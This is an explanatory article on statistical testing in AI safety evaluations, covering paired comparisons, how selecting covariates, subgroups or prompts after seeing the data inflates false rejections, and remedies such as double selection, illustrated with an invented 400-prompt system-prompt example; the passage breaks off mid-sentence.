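# Testing the effect of an AI safety intervention after selecting covariates, subgroups or prompts

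## What a p-value promises and what selection changes

AI safety evaluations measure how often a model does something its developers don't want, such as helping with a dangerous request. Many compare the model with and without a safety intervention, like a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), further training or an output filter. The comparison is noisy because the set of test prompts is finite, so evaluators often report a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the intervention had no effect.

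The usual p-value calculation assumes that the evaluator chose the analysis before seeing the results. But people often use the same data to choose which variables to adjust for, or which group of prompts to report, and then to run the test. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace criticism of this practice back to Koopmans, who wrote in 1949 that researchers "constantly take hints from the data" about which hypotheses to test, and to Breiman, who called it a quiet scandal in 1992. The field that tries to correct for such selection is called selective inference, or post-selection inference.

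### A running example

Suppose an evaluator has 400 prompts, 20 in each of 20 harm categories such as self-harm, fraud and weapons. The model answers every prompt twice, once with a safety system prompt and once without, which makes this a paired design. A judge, usually another language model, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The evaluator has also recorded 60 features of each prompt, such as its length, its language and whether it involves role play. The example is invented, but its size and structure are typical. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used SORRY-Bench, a real benchmark with 440 prompts in 44 categories of 10.

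Say the results come out like this:

| | Harmful with system prompt | Harmless with system prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless without it | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The harmful rate falls from 25% to 20%, a difference of −5 percentage points.

### From a difference to a p-value

The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the system prompt makes no difference to the average rate of harmful answers. To judge whether 5 points is a lot, the evaluator needs a standard error, which estimates how far the measured difference would typically be from the true one if the evaluation were repeated many times, each time with 400 fresh prompts of the same kind.

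Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the differences prompt by prompt. Give a prompt −1 if the system prompt removed a harmful answer, +1 if it introduced one and 0 if nothing changed. With $d_i$ for the score of prompt $i$, $\bar d$ for the average and $n = 400$,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

which comes to 2.2 points. Treating the two columns of answers as unrelated samples would give 2.9. Pairing helps because prompts that draw a harmful answer in one condition tend to draw one in the other, and that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction.

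Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the test statistic, $z = -2.25$. If the null hypothesis is true, $z$ behaves approximately like a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. About 2.5% of that curve lies at least 2.25 away from zero in either direction, so the p-value is 0.025. (The unpaired version gives 0.09 from the same answers.)

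*The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published by Wasserstein and Lazar for the American Statistical Association in 2016, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. This is a probability of data given a hypothesis, so a p-value of 0.025 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2.5% chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value counts against all the assumptions behind it taken together, not just the null hypothesis. One of those assumptions is that intermediate results did not determine which analyses the researcher presented.

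A test turns the p-value into a decision, typically rejecting the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less. The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis. A nominal 5% test should have size 5%, and any gap between its actual and nominal size is called size distortion.

### Why the analysis has to come first

If the system prompt has no effect and the evaluator repeats the whole exercise thousands of times with fresh prompts, each repetition yields a $z$ drawn from the null distribution. The p-value is the share of that distribution that lies at least as far out as $z$. A random draw lands in the outer 20% one time in five, so p-values of 0.20 or less turn up 20% of the time. The same reasoning gives $\Pr(p \le \alpha) = \alpha$ for any cutoff $\alpha$, which means that the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis. Greenland (2023),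 in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, gives the slightly weaker condition that many sources use to define a valid p-value. Under that condition, p-values may also run larger than uniform, as they can with counts, because the probability that $p \le \alpha$ still never exceeds $\alpha$.

All of this depends on the evaluator ranking $z$ against the distribution it actually came from. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives a small example of what happens otherwise. Researchers measure many effects, all truly zero, and test only those with $|z| > 1$. About 32% of null results meet that condition, so the p-values of the tested effects are spread evenly between 0 and 0.32 instead of between 0 and 1. The share below 0.05 is then 0.05/0.32, or about 16%. Bringing the error rate among tested hypotheses back to 5% requires raising the cutoff for $|z|$ from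 1.96 to 2.41.

Selection can change a test's null distribution even when, as in that example, nobody runs a second test on the same effect. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) writes $y$ for the data and $\phi$ for all the choices in an analysis. An analysis fixed beforehand computes $T(y;\phi)$, and the textbook null distribution is for this statistic. An analyst who looks at the data, makes one sensible choice and runs one test computes $T(y;\phi(y))$, because other data would have led to another sensible choice. An evaluator who picks the more favourable of two independent analyses, by eye or by calculation, rejects a true null hypothesis with probability $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. If the two analyses overlap heavily, the probability is closer to 5%.

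"In advance" is a slightly loose way of stating the requirement, which is that the choice carries no information about the noise in the data used for the test. An evaluator who reads all 400 prompts and chooses covariates before the model has answered any of them meets this requirement. Fithian and colleagues note that choices based on earlier experiments are random but independent of the new data, so the ordinary test keeps its size.

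### Regression adjustment, the lasso and stepwise selection

A covariate is a recorded feature of a prompt, participant or run, other than the intervention and the outcome, that may enter the analysis. Regression adjustment brings covariates in by modelling the outcome as a sum:

$$y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_{60}x_{i60} + \text{error}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, $D_i$ is 1 when the system prompt is on, and the $x$'s are the 60 features. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The coefficient $\tau$ estimates how much the rate of harmful answers differs with and without the system prompt among prompts with the same features, as far as a linear model can adjust for those features.

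In the paired example, the two arms contain identical prompts, so there is no imbalance to correct. An evaluator working from logs might instead have 400 conversations, some run with the system prompt and some without. If the operators switched it on mainly for risky traffic, the raw difference mixes the effect of the system prompt with the riskiness of the prompts. Adjusting for all 60 features reduces precision, and such an adjustment is impossible with more features than observations, so analysts want to use the data to choose a shorter list.

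The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, does this with a penalty. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

The first part is the least-squares criterion. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, where the analyst sets or tunes $\lambda$. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated covariates scaled to unit length, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and stops at zero if it gets there. Weak covariates get a coefficient of exactly zero and drop out. The remaining covariates form the selected model, one of $2^{60}$ possible subsets here, or about a billion billion. Since the penalty has also shrunk the nonzero coefficients, analysts commonly refit an ordinary regression on the selected covariates. The naive test takes its p-value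 from this refit, as if the analyst had never considered the other features.

Stepwise selection is older and cruder. The forward version starts with no covariates, tries each of the 60 in turn, and keeps the one that improves the fit most. It keeps adding covariates this way until no addition passes a significance test or improves a fit score. The backward version starts with all 60 and removes the least useful covariate at each step. Stanford University's course notes *Data snooping* run the forward version on 100 datasets of pure noise, each with 100 observations and 40 features. The software's p-values for the selected features were below 0.05 in 50% of cases. Selecting features on 60% of each dataset and testing them on the rest reduced this to 4%.

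Those p-values are for the selected covariates. An evaluator cares about $\tau$, and can keep the intervention in the regression whichever covariates selection drops. Selection can still distort the p-value for $\tau$, sometimes badly, by leaving out covariates that mattered.

### Three acts of selection

Gelman and Loken's $\phi$ groups together control variables, rules for excluding data, and the choice of which effect to look at. Separating them is useful in an AI evaluation because they affect the test differently.

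**Choosing covariates does not change the question.** The evaluator wants to know whether the system prompt changes the harmful rate on prompts like these, whether or not the regression includes prompt length. Fithian and colleagues point out that the effect of IQ on salary and the effect of IQ on salary after adjusting for education are different questions, but they treat each coefficient as a target in its own right. The evaluator has one target and uses covariates to help estimate it, which works as long as the intervention cannot affect the covariates. All 60 features in the example meet this condition because they describe the prompt. The length of the model's answer would not, because a system prompt may well shorten answers, and adjusting for answer length would then remove part of the effect the evaluator set out to measure.

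**Choosing a subgroup or an outcome after seeing the data changes which null hypothesis is tested.** Suppose the evaluator sees that the drop is largest for self-harm prompts and tests that category. The null hypothesis is now that the system prompt has no effect on self-harm prompts, and the evaluator chose it because those 20 prompts happened to show the largest drop. Replacing the harmful-answer rate with a toxicity score after seeing both also lets the data choose the hypothesis. How much this selection distorts the results depends on how strong the real pattern is. Neufeld and colleagues studied this in simulations with a regression tree, an algorithm that splits data into similar groups. They computed 90% confidence intervals (ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten) for the average outcome in each group, using the same data that the tree had used to find the groups.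 The intervals contained the true value 36% of the time when there was no real pattern and 91% of the time when there was a strong one, because a strong pattern led the algorithm to nearly the same groups whatever the noise.

**Choosing prompts or configurations changes the data.** If an evaluator scores only the 100 prompts in the table above on which the unprotected model misbehaves, the system prompt fixes 50 of them, a drop of 50 points compared with 5 on the full set. On prompts picked this way, the difference can only be zero or a reduction. If the evaluator instead picks the 80 prompts that drew a harmful answer *with* the system prompt, the harmful rate is 62.5% without it and 100% with it, so the system prompt appears to cause harm. Trying several wordings of the system prompt and reporting the best one also changes the data, because the search determines which set of answers is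 tested.

### What the 400 prompts can stand for

Even without selection, a p-value accounts only for the kinds of variation included in its standard error. The standard error above came from differences between prompts, so the p-value concerns inference to other prompts. Miller explicitly treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a larger, unseen population. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

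The standard error also depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts. If the 20 categories are all the categories of interest, the 400 prompts count as 400 units. If they are a sample from a longer list of harms, results for prompts within a category may be correlated, which makes the effective number of units smaller. A correlation of just 0.05 between the differences within a category would raise the standard error in the example from 2.2 to 3.1 points and the p-value from 0.025 to about 0.11. Miller found a much larger correction on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error that allowed for clustering was three times the naive one.

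Repeated answers to one prompt reduce noise but do not add units. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from sampling questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In paired comparisons, Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

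An ordinary standard error also leaves out variation from the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports naive standard errors 53–70% smaller than corrected ones in two applications. One was a safety benchmark on which the choice of judge model alone accounted for 44% of the variance. Those figures are for average scores. In a paired comparison, a judge's general leniency partly cancels, so the naive standard error could be closer to the corrected one.

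Training interventions are the hardest case. A system prompt leaves the model's weights alone, so both arms of the running example use the same trained model, and the result holds for that model. If the intervention is instead a training step, the evaluator usually has one trained model per arm. Testing them on four hundred prompts then gives good evidence about those two models but very little about the training step, because a second run of the same recipe with a different random seed would have produced a different model. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five runs. An unpaired test over the 440 prompts would give the gap between the lowest and highest scores a p-value of about 0.001. Choosing the two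 extremes exaggerates the gap, but the test would be right that those two models differ. That difference isn't evidence about the recipe, because both models were trained with the same one.

The amount of seed variation is also hard to predict. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares image generators trained on data with 1.21% unsafe images and with none, using five trained models per arm. The training seed explained 6% of the variance in unsafe output in one arm and 55% in the other, though the difference between the arms held up despite this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, retraining one configuration with new seeds changed accuracy by more than any intervention tested and overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They estimated that confirming even their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training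 runs per arm.

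## How the test fails after lasso or stepwise selection of covariates

Logged conversations lack the built-in balance of the paired design, so dropping a covariate can bias the test. Suppose operators switched the system prompt on in 85% of 200 conversations flagged as risky and in 15% of 200 others. Suppose also that the system prompt has no effect, and that risky conversations draw harmful answers 8 percentage points more often. The share of risky conversations is 70 points higher in the arm with the system prompt, so the harmful rate there will be 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points higher on average. If about 20% of answers are harmful overall, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points.

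Including the risk flag in the regression removes this bias. But an evaluator who keeps the flag only if it is statistically significant will usually drop it, because its coefficient is 8 points with a standard error of 5.6, which gives a typical t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of only 1.4. The evaluator then tests the system prompt using a difference that is biased by 1.4 standard errors. The bias could also hide a real benefit, since a system prompt that cut harmful answers by 5.6 points would appear, on average, to do nothing.

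### The error with one covariate

The size of the test can be worked out exactly in a simplified version of this example. Let

$$y_i = \tau D_i + \beta x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $D$ is the intervention and $x$ the covariate, both rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, with correlation $\rho$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with a known variance of one. (On this scale the logged conversations have $\rho = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$.) The null hypothesis $\tau = 0$ is true. The analyst regresses $y$ on both variables, drops $x$ if its t-statistic is between −1.96 and 1.96, and runs the ordinary 5% test of $\tau$ in whichever regression is left. With one covariate, this is backward stepwise selection.

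Consider first the regression without $x$. Its estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{short}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i y_i = \tau + \rho\beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\varepsilon_i$$

The last term is noise with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is also the standard error. The middle term is the bias from leaving $x$ out. If $\beta = b/\sqrt n$, the bias is $\rho b/\sqrt n$, or $\rho b$ standard errors at any sample size. The test statistic $z_{\text{short}}$ is then normal with mean $\rho b$ and variance one, but the test assumes a mean of zero.

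The chance of dropping $x$ depends on its t-statistic, $t_x$, in the regression with both variables. The standard error of $\hat\beta$ in that regression is $1/\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}$, because only the part of $x$ that doesn't move with $D$ helps to estimate the coefficient. So $t_x$ is normal with mean $b\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and variance one. A stronger correlation between $x$ and $D$ therefore increases the bias from dropping $x$ and also makes $x$ harder to detect.

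Since $t_x$ depends only on the part of $x$ unrelated to $D$, it is independent of $z_{\text{short}}$. The probability of a false rejection is then

$$P(|t_x|<1.96)\,P(|z_{\text{short}}|>1.96) \;+\; P(|t_x|\ge 1.96,\ |z_{\text{full}}|>1.96)$$

where $z_{\text{full}} = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_{\text{short}} - \rho\,t_x$ is the test statistic when $x$ stays in. For $\rho = 0.7$ and $b = 2$, the first term is 0.702 × 0.288 = 0.202. Numerical integration of the second gives 0.024. The nominal 5% test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis about 23% of the time. Other values give:

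| $\rho$ | $b$ | Chance of dropping $x$ | Rejection rate when $x$ is out | Overall rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 48% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 89% | 11% | 11.5% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 70% | 29% | 22.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 43% | 56% | 26.3% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 18% | 80% | 17.7% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1% | 99% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 74% | 77% | 59.7% |

With $\rho = 0.7$, the error rate peaks at about 27%, near $b = 2.8$. When $b$ is smaller, omitting $x$ biases the test less. When $b$ is much larger, omitting $x$ would severely bias the test, but the analyst almost never drops it. The error rate is therefore highest for covariates that matter enough to bias the test but not enough to be reliably detected. With $\rho = 0$, omitting $x$ causes no bias and the test keeps its size. This matters for AI evaluations because randomly assigning the intervention brings $\rho$ close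 to zero.

In the row with $b = 0$, the covariate is irrelevant, so dropping it is correct, but the error rate is still 6.4%. The excess comes from the 5% of datasets in which $x$ looks significant by chance. The errors in the two coefficient estimates are negatively correlated, so when $\beta$ is badly overestimated, $\tau$ tends to be underestimated.

Always keeping $x$ would give exactly 5% in every row. It would also make the standard error 1.4 times as large when $\rho = 0.7$, which is why people are tempted to drop $x$. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013) work through a similar one-covariate case in the *Supplementary Appendix* to their paper on selecting controls. They call the naive estimator "too good" when $\beta$ is zero, because its variance is then lower than any estimator that behaves well for all values of $\beta$ can achieve. In exchange, it performs worse when $\beta$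 is small but not zero.

### Does more data solve the problem?

An effect of size $b/\sqrt n$ represents a covariate that is near the limit of detection at whatever sample size the evaluator has. The actual effect of risky conversations on harmful answers doesn't shrink as the evaluator collects more logs. With 60 recorded features, it would be surprising if none were near the limit of detection.

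Holding $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and letting the sample grow gives the following, again with $\rho = 0.7$:

| Sample size | 100 | 400 | 900 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 11.5% | 22.6% | 26.3% | 17.7% | 5.5% |

So the test eventually recovers, but going from 100 conversations to 900 more than doubles the error. The bias stays the same while the standard error shrinks, and for a while this raises the error more than the improved chance of keeping $x$ lowers it.

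Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that an analyst can ignore the selection step in large samples if the selection rule is consistent. A rule is consistent if the probability that it picks exactly the right covariates goes to one as the sample grows. People often defend the naive test by arguing that such a rule almost always picks the right model when the sample is large.

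The defence confuses two kinds of guarantee. A test is *pointwise* valid if, for each fixed value of $\beta$, its size approaches 5% as $n$ grows. It is *uniformly* valid if the worst size over all values of $\beta$ approaches 5%. In symbols, with $R_n(\beta)$ for the false rejection rate, pointwise validity means

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} R_n(\beta) = 0.05 \quad \text{for each } \beta$$

and uniform validity means

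$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_\beta R_n(\beta) = 0.05$$

where sup stands for the largest value. Under pointwise validity, the sample size needed to get near 5% can depend on $\beta$, which the evaluator doesn't know. There may be no sample size that is large enough for every $\beta$, and so the guarantee has little to offer someone with 400 conversations.

Consistent selection makes the worst case worse. To be consistent, a rule has to stop admitting irrelevant covariates as the sample grows, which requires a cutoff that rises with the sample size. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a popular fit score, has such a cutoff. It keeps $x$ when $|t_x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 2.1 at $n = 100$, 3.0 at 10,000 and 3.7 at a million. With a higher cutoff, the analyst can drop covariates whose omission causes more bias. In the one-covariate example with $\rho = 0.7$, the worst false rejection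 rate is about 30% with 100 observations, 51% with 10,000 and two thirds with a million, and it keeps rising towards 100%. For any fixed $\beta$, the rate still tends to 5%, but the $\beta$ with the worst rate shrinks as the sample grows, from about 0.29 with 100 observations to about 0.004 with a million.

### Why the evaluator cannot just estimate the right distribution

The naive test compares its statistic with the wrong null distribution, one that ignores selection. Correcting the test requires the null distribution that allows for selection, which the formula above gives only for a known $b$.

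The evaluator can estimate $b$ by $\sqrt n\,\hat\beta$. The standard error of this estimate is $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 1.4 when $\rho = 0.7$, and does not depend on $n$. With more data, the estimate of $\beta$ becomes more precise, but the values of $\beta$ that distort the test shrink at the same rate. If $\sqrt n\,\hat\beta = 2$, the 95% confidence interval for $b$ is roughly −0.7 to 4.7. Across that range, the size of the naive test varies from 6% to 27%.

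Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate the Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove a general version of this. They take a linear regression with normal noise in which some coefficients are of interest and stay in the model, while the data decide which of the others to keep. The leading case is a sequence of t-tests that checks covariates in a fixed order and stops at the first significant one. Let $G_{n,\theta}(t)$ be the distribution function of the resulting estimator, centred and scaled, where $\theta$ collects all the true coefficients. Constructing an estimate $\hat G_n(t)$ that is pointwise consistent is fairly easy. For each fixed $\theta$ and each margin $\delta$,

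$$P_\theta\left(|\hat G_n(t) - G_{n,\theta}(t)| > \delta\right) \to 0$$

But any estimate with this property also satisfies

$$\sup_{\|\theta\|<R} P_\theta\left(|\hat G_n(t) - G_{n,\theta}(t)| > \delta\right) \to 1$$

for some radius $R$ and some positive $\delta$ that don't depend on which estimate the analyst chose. However large the sample, there are true coefficients for which the estimated distribution is almost certain to be off by more than $\delta$. These bad cases sit close together, within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is the region that $b$ describes in the one-covariate example. Dropping the requirement of pointwise consistency doesn't rescue the idea either, because the probability of a large error still has a positive lower bound for every possible estimator.

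The result rules out the bootstrap as a general fix, although many analysts would try it first. A bootstrap resamples the data many times, repeats the selection each time and measures how the final estimate varies. But the resampled datasets are centred on $\hat\beta$ instead of $\beta$, so they reproduce the test's behaviour at the wrong $b$. The theorem covers estimators that use extra randomness, so it applies to every resampling scheme. Leeb and Pötscher also extend it to selection by AIC (Akaike's information criterion, another fit score) and by thresholding, and argue that most if not all selection procedures have the same problem.

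*Can One Estimate the Conditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2006) shows that the estimator's distribution also can't be estimated reliably conditional on the selected model. This conditional distribution covers only datasets that would have led to the same model, which may be the more relevant comparison once the procedure has chosen one. The limiting probability of a large error in estimating it is bounded away from zero, rather than going to one as in the unconditional case, but the lower bound is often quite large.

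*Post-Selection Inference*, a review of the field by Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner, explains why valid inference after selection is still possible despite these theorems. The theorems concern one estimator, the ordinary regression refitted on the selected covariates, and one target, the coefficient in the full model. An analyst can avoid the problem by changing the target to the coefficient in whichever model was selected, or by keeping the target and using a different estimator. Only the second option suits an evaluator who wants to know what the system prompt does. The first measures the effect after adjusting for whichever covariates the lasso kept, which is not what the evaluator set out to measure and, in the logged conversations, includes the bias from omitting the risk flag.

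### The lasso with 200 covariates

With one covariate, the lasso acts like a t-test with a high cutoff. The cutoff rises with the penalty, which analysts increase when there are more candidates so that the lasso rarely selects noise. The formula Belloni and colleagues use, with 200 candidates and their recommended settings, implies a cutoff of about 4.0 standard errors for a covariate uncorrelated with the intervention. If the correlation is 0.7, the cutoff is 5.6, because the intervention is unpenalised and accounts for the variation they share before the lasso considers the covariate. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 5.6 in the one-covariate example increases the worst false rejection rate from 27% to 94%.

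*Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2012) tests this by simulation. Each dataset has 100 observations and 200 covariates. Neighbouring covariates have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation falls with distance. The intervention is a continuous variable that depends on the covariates plus noise, and its true effect on the outcome is 0.5. In the main design, Design 1, the $j$-th covariate has a coefficient proportional to $1/j^2$ in the equations for both the intervention and the outcome. The first few covariates therefore carry nearly all the information, which is the sparsity the lasso needs.

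The naive procedure runs the lasso on the outcome, with the intervention always kept in, followed by the usual refit. Double selection also keeps the covariates that predict the intervention. In each of 1,000 datasets per setting, both procedures test the true hypothesis that the effect is 0.5, using standard errors that allow the noise to vary in size. The settings differ in how much of the variance in the intervention and in the outcome the covariates explain. The rejection rates, which should all be 5%, are:

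| Variance explained in intervention | Variance explained in outcome | Design 1: naive | Design 1: double | Design 2: naive | Design 2: double | Design 3: naive | Design 3: double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20.5% | 6.3% | 13.9% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 9.7% | 8.1% | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 0% | 98.7% | 7.4% | 99.4% | 8.2% | 94.0% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 99.3% | 8.3% | 95.3% | 8.6% |

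Design 2 lets the amount of noise depend on the covariates, and Design 3 adds many small random coefficients, which strains the sparsity assumption.

In the rows with 0%, the covariates explain none of the outcome when it is regressed on them alone, but leaving them out can still ruin the test. The covariates affect the outcome both directly and through the intervention, and in these rows the two effects cancel exactly. A lasso that selects covariates only for predicting the outcome therefore has very little signal to detect. Leaving out every covariate would bias the estimated effect by −0.5 times the share of the intervention's variance that the covariates explain. In the third row that bias is −0.4, and the typical error (root mean squared error) of the naive estimate in Design 1 was 0.402, so the lasso was dropping nearly everything that mattered.

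The fourth row is more worrying because it involves no such cancellation. The covariates explain 80% of the outcome's variance and have a strong direct effect, yet the naive test still rejects 97.4% of the time. The typical error was 0.489, close to the bias of about 0.49 that would result from dropping all the covariates. The intervention is so closely related to the covariates that it acts as a proxy for them in the regression, leaving little for them to explain when the lasso selects variables. In the second row, the covariates also have a strong direct effect but are only weakly related to the intervention, so the lasso finds the important ones and the test rejects at close to its nominal rate.

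Double selection does far better but still rejects slightly too often. With 1,000 datasets, a true rate of 5% would usually give an estimate between 3.6% and 6.4%, so the 7.4% in Design 1 is a small but real distortion. In Design 2, an idealised version of double selection that uses the true coefficients still rejects 7.2% to 8.5% of the time, so part of the excess there comes from something other than selection, probably the standard errors.

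Covariates that explain 80% of the intervention are arguably an extreme case, though perhaps not for logged conversations, where operators often switch a safeguard on by a rule that uses features in the log. How badly the naive test fails does depend on how much of the intervention the covariates explain. Across the full grid of settings, the test reliably kept its size only when they explained none of it.

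### Why the naive estimate has two peaks

Belloni and colleagues also plot the distribution of the two estimates over 10,000 datasets, in a milder version of Design 1 where the covariates explain half the variance in each equation. The double-selection estimates very closely follow the bell curve that the test assumes, while the naive estimates form two separate humps.

The one-covariate example shows how the test statistic's distribution can have two humps. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $b = 3$, the analyst drops $x$ in 74% of datasets, where the statistic is centred on 2.7. In the other 26%, the analyst keeps $x$ and the statistic is centred on about −1.1 rather than zero. This happens because the analyst keeps $x$ only when its estimated effect is large. At this $b$, a large estimate has usually been inflated by chance, and overestimating $\beta$ makes the estimate of $\tau$ too low. The overall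 distribution therefore has a tall hump on the right, a smaller one on the left, and relatively little in the middle, where the standard normal curve peaks.

Widening the standard error is a poor fix because it would account for extra noise but not for bias. The naive estimate comes from one of two regressions with different biases, depending on the outcome of selection, and the evaluator can't tell from the estimate alone how far off that regression is.

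### When the selected covariates look significant

All of these errors concern $\tau$, the effect of the intervention, and come from leaving out covariates that matter. A separate error arises when the analyst keeps covariates that don't matter and then reports *their* p-values. David Freedman described this error in 1983, and statisticians often call it Freedman's paradox.

Suppose that none of the 60 recorded prompt features is related to harmful answers. The evaluator regresses the outcome on all 60, keeps those with p-values below 0.25 and reruns the regression on the features that remain. On average, 15 features are kept. Their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, so about 3 of the 15 fall below 0.05. Chance predicts 3 significant features out of 60, but 3 out of 15 looks like evidence of a real effect because chance would produce fewer than 1 on average among 15 features that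 had not been selected by p-value.

The joint test of the selected features is even more misleading. If we assume for simplicity that the features are uncorrelated and the noise level is known, the joint test statistic is the sum of the selected features' squared z-statistics, and it averages about 43. For 15 features chosen in advance, this sum would exceed 38 in only one of a thousand datasets of pure noise. The second regression seems to explain harmful answers very well, although every feature in it is noise. The Stanford course notes show the same problem with forward selection on pure noise.

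Searching for the single best covariate also makes the usual confidence interval unreliable. Kuchibhotla and colleagues simulate 500 observations of an outcome and up to 100 unrelated covariates, pick the covariate most correlated with the outcome, and compute an ordinary 95% confidence interval for its coefficient. The more candidates there are, the less often the interval contains the true value of zero. With $d$ independent covariates, it contains zero only if none of them is significant at the 5% level, and the probability of that is about $0.95^d$. This is 77% for 5 candidates, 28% for 25 and less than 1% for 100.

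They also plot the estimated coefficient of one pure-noise covariate in the datasets where forward selection kept it. This distribution also has two peaks, but for a different reason than the distribution of the estimate of $\tau$. Forward selection keeps the covariate only when its estimated coefficient is well away from zero, in either direction, so estimates near zero are missing.

An evaluator may be exposed to only one of these errors. If a coin flip decided which conversations got the system prompt, a claim that the prompt reduces harmful answers can remain fairly reliable after covariate selection, while a claim in the same report that role play and prompt length drive harmful answers may be an artefact of the search. A stricter penalty lets fewer noise features through, which helps with Freedman's paradox, but in observational logs it also drops more of the covariates that were limiting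 the bias.

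## When the evaluator assigns the intervention

Suppose a coin flip decides which of the same 400 logged conversations get the system prompt. Half are still risky, and risky conversations still get harmful answers 8 percentage points more often. With about 200 conversations in each arm, the share of risky ones will typically differ between the arms by about 5 points in either direction, compared with 70 points when the operators chose. Leaving out the risk flag now shifts the estimated effect by about 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points, against a standard error of 4 points. An imbalance of more than 10 points happens about one time in twenty, and even a 10-point imbalance would raise the false rejection rate of a 5% test only to about 5.5%.

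The shift averages to zero over repeated coin flips. The ordinary standard error already accounts for it, because riskiness is part of the variation in outcomes within each arm.

Selecting covariates with the lasso does little further harm, because whether the lasso keeps the risk flag depends on how well the flag predicts harmful answers, and that is almost unrelated to which arm got more risky conversations by chance.

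Omitting a covariate does cost precision. With equal arms, adjustment changes the standard error to roughly

$$SE_{\text{adjusted}} = SE_{\text{unadjusted}}\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance within arms that the covariates explain. The risk flag explains about 1%, so dropping it makes the standard error about 0.5% larger. Covariates that explained half the variance would cut the standard error by 29%, which is worth as much as doubling the sample. Covariates that good are rare. Lin (2012), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, cites a review of eight social experiments in which $R^2$ exceeded 0.3 only for standardised test scores and Medicaid costs, and only when the covariates included an earlier measurement of the outcome. The nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation is probably how earlier models answered the same prompts.

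### Regression without believing the model

Some researchers have distrusted regression adjustment in experiments since Freedman (2008) criticised it in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*. Freedman uses Neyman's framework, where each unit has one fixed outcome under each treatment and only the assignment is random. A regression adds the assumptions that the outcome is a linear function of the covariates and that the effect is the same for every unit, and randomisation does not justify either of them.

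As a result, the adjusted estimate has a bias of order $1/n$ and can be less precise than the unadjusted one, and the usual standard errors can be too large or too small, however large the sample. In one of Freedman's examples with three arms, the true variance of the estimated difference between two of them is $6/n$. The usual formula gives $8/n$ or $5/n$, depending on how noisy the outcomes are in the third arm, which isn't part of the comparison. An evaluator who tests two system prompts against no system prompt in a single regression is using this design.

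Lin accepts the mathematics and argues that in large enough samples the problems are either minor or easy to fix. The bias shrinks like $1/n$ while the standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias soon stops mattering. A "sandwich" standard error, which doesn't assume that all observations are equally noisy, is correct or slightly too large in big samples. The loss of precision comes from forcing one slope on both arms, and the remedy is to let each arm have its own:

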